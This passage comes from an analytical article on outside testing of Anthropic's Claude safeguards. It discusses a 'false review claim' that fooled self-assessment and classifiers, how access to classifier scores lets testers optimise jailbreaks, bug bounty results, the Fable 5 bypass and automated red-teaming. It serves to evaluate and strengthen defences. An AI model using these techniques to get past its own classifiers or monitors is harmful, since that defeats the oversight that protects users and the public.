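The live-blocking test involved attackers, but it is unclear whether any of them tried to influence the assessor with a false review claim. The headline results from Zhang and colleagues include no separate figure for such attempts. The 78% figure alone could not reveal the problem, because it measures agreement with another language model that judges the same conversations. If a false claim led both models to judge a conversation harmless, that conversation would not count as a miss.

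The training method could reinforce this blind spot. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic used a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to write example assessments, and later rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. Claude could learn that model's mistakes as well. The article also reports that self-assessment still worked well on cyberattacks and financial fraud after Anthropic removed those categories from the training data. This is encouraging for new kinds of harm, but a false claim of review can be used to excuse any kind of harm, and the assessor could recognise the subject and still accept the excuse.

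Larger models were much better assessors in Anthropic's tests. The same article gives detection rates of about 16% for the smallest of four models and 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. But models that are more accurate on ordinary conversations may not be more resistant to false claims. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, misleading expert notes swayed the more accurate of the two Claude judges more than the other.

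Self-assessment is also less independent than a separate classifier. The software developer O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate classifier is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate, whereas self-assessment has the same model review the exchange with the persuasive text still in its context. He expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's own reasoning cannot override. For false authorization claims, such a control would have to check permission against a record outside the conversation, because Claude and the classifiers all depend on text that the attacker helped to write.

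## What does the case teach about testing safeguards?

Anthropic drew three lessons from its work with CAISI and AISI: give testers deep access, keep testing, and use several kinds of testers. The false review claim supports all three, though less strongly than it first appears. Anthropic has not said which kind of access led to the discovery, and members of the public with much less access had already used prompt injection successfully against an earlier system.

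### What the testers' access allowed them to do

Anthropic gave the institutes prototypes of its safeguards before launch. A flaw in a prototype endangers nobody, and the developer can still change the design.

The company also gave testers models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards. Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and adapt it as the defences increased. Comparing versions also helps to locate a fault. When the full system refuses a request, an outsider may not know whether Claude declined it or a classifier blocked it, but a tester who can remove the classifier can find out by repeating the request without it.

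An attack that disguises a question well enough to pass a classifier may also confuse Claude into giving a useless answer. Testers could score how much harmful detail an attack had obtained by comparing Claude's answer with a helpful-only model's. They could also use helpful-only models to measure what the model was capable of without refusals.

Anthropic also shared internal documents, including details of the architecture, known vulnerabilities and the specific requests its rules prohibit. These let the testers concentrate on likely weak points.

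Finally, the testers could see the classifiers' scores, which showed how close a blocked message came to getting through. A user of the public product learns only whether the system blocked the message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request scores 5 and the system blocks anything above 0. The tester has 20 possible changes to try. Three of them lower the score by 2 each, and the other 17 raise it by 2 each, so the request gets through only with all three helpful changes and none of the others. There are 1,140 ways to choose three changes from 20, so someone without scores might need over a thousand attempts. Someone with scores could try each change once, identify the three that help, and succeed on the 21st attempt. Real effects would not add up so neatly, but the advantage can be large.

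It is less clear that the testers needed this advantage to find the false review claim. A single claim may have been enough to defeat detection, in which case an ordinary user could have found it by guessing.

### Repeated tests and different testers

Anthropic argues that testing should be repeated because outside teams need time to learn a system before they can find its more complex flaws. It kept daily communication channels open with the institutes during critical phases. Repeated testing also matters after a fix, but Anthropic has not said whether the institutes tried reworded versions of the false review claim on the patched classifiers.

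One reason to use several kinds of tester is that they find different flaws. A bug bounty attracts many reports from people with varied skills, and a specialist team can look for subtle flaws that take technical knowledge to find. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers a standing channel for reporting universal jailbreaks, which the company also uses to test its monitoring.

Two public tests of early classifiers can be roughly compared with the government work. The figures come from the January 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues and from two Anthropic posts.

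| | First bug bounty | Public demo, February 2025 | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 | Unpublished |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours | Unpublished |
| Forbidden questions | 10 on CBRN weapons | 8 on chemical weapons | Unpublished |
| Help for attackers | Description of the architecture, some feedback on submissions | Automatic grading of answers | Scores, internal documents, unprotected models |
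| Universal jailbreaks | None | One | Several |

The bounty participants submitted 113 reports, and prompt injection was among their common techniques. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail of a helpful-only model. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as that model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful participants mainly took advantage of the grading, either by rephrasing questions to sound harmless or by drawing out very long answers that collected points through length.

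It took five days for anyone to pass all eight questions in the demo. Anthropic pointed out that the automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would have. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences.

Some bounty participants may have tried a false review claim and failed because their target was much stricter, so the case doesn't show that specialists with deep access found what hundreds of other people had missed. The bounty prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a public product. A false claim is less likely to get past a strict classifier. In the earlier invented example, a claim reduced the estimated probability of harm to about 17%, which a system that blocks above 10% would still block.

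The goals also differed. The bounty paid according to the number of questions answered, so a participant who fooled a classifier but could not get a detailed answer from Claude earned nothing for it. Government testers could report a weakness in one part of the system. Anthropic has not published a test that measures the value of access itself, which would require giving similar testers the same classifier and showing the scores to only half of them.

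### Would real attackers have found the flaw?

Deep access may lead testers to faults that no real attacker would discover. From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policies and the written reasoning of its safety monitors, let it turn off some protections, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. In its parallel post, OpenAI wrote that real attackers would have none of this access and would find some of the same failures much harder to reach.

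AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products and enforcement and by training its classifiers further. According to OpenAI, AISI thought that by the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one.

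This is a good reason not to treat every laboratory finding as an imminent threat. It applies best to attacks that take many attempts to develop and much skill to use. A false review claim might take skill to discover, but anyone who learned the wording could presumably copy it without the discoverer's access.

A developer that learns of a flaw before launch can also redesign the system without interrupting a service or wondering who has already exploited the flaw. A safeguard that depends on secrecy will fail when the secret gets out, which can happen because documents leak, employees change jobs, and attackers can learn a good deal from what a system refuses. Secrecy can still slow an attacker down. Anthropic published the first-generation input classifier's template but keeps other details private, and it withholds parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals,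 partly to avoid informing attackers.

The public demo is further evidence against dismissing the finding, since its participants used prompt injection successfully without classifier scores or internal documents.

### Who confirms that a fix works?

Only Anthropic has described the false review claim, and it chose which findings to include as examples. NIST's endorsement refers to "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's research. This supports the claim that the testing was useful but does not independently confirm the bypass or the patch.

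Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the problem. It also admitted that it was still using one universal jailbreak to improve its safeguards, so its examples included a flaw it had not yet fixed.

The company was more forthcoming about Claude Fable 5. Three days after the model's release in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on it. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not reliably check their nationality, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

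Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company gave no figure for the increase. It argued that the original bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The 99% figure covers the specific technique that Amazon reported, so it does not measure how well the classifier would handle a variation. An attacker could also try repeatedly. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the model may provide some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

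CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", and Infosecurity Magazine also attributed that verdict to the company. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a public statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. His statement confirms the government's decision but includes no test results. The public therefore knows much more about this flaw and its fix than about the false review claim, but still has to rely on Anthropic for the result of the retest.

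In the same post, Anthropic proposed rating a jailbreak's severity on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. With scores like these for the false review claim, the public would have known how serious it was without seeing the wording.

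### Automated testers

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system that outperformed the participants in bug bounties the company had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The system attempted the same eight questions against the same three generations of production classifiers. Across the 24 pairs of question and classifier, it beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

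The result is impressive, but Anthropic set the test and judged it. The company's summary does not specify what access the system had, though it has promised a fuller account. If the system could see classifier scores and the human participants could not, the comparison measured access as well as skill. The 24 results are also not independent, because one strong technique could win on many questions. Beating the best submission on each question separately does not establish that the system found a universal jailbreak.

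Payment rules could have affected the human results. In the first bounty, participants could earn the reward for a question once their answer had half the detail of a helpful-only model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. If the 2026 bounties had a similar rule, some participants may have stopped before doing their best.

Even so, the result makes a bounty that finds nothing less reassuring. The first bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes more than 1,700 hours of testing in which no attack on the production system got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. These totals measure human effort, but an automated system may find in two days what people missed.

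False authorization claims are particularly well suited to automated testing, because a developer could generate hundreds of variations and run them against every new classifier. Anthropic has not said whether its automated system does this. The system was compared with bounty participants, not with CAISI or AISI, so it is also unclear whether it could replace specialists. Government testers had already built their own automated system by September 2025, so specialists and automation can work together.

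### Government testing since May 2026

In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, and that it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would share new safeguards for independent testing.

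More companies now take part, but the public can see less of the process. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the government finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports concern the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name. However, the centre and two other agencies issued guidance on AI incidents in October, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

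British access to new models for testing has become less certain. In September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. That month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By October, AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, though the minister responsible did not name them all. Applying Anthropic's lesson about repeated testing depends on continued access, which voluntary agreements do not guarantee.

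Private evaluators may make up for some of the lost openness. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its internal models and systems, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that public findings will follow. Their first assignments are to examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it if they didn't. None of the assignments described tests classifiers against biological weapons.
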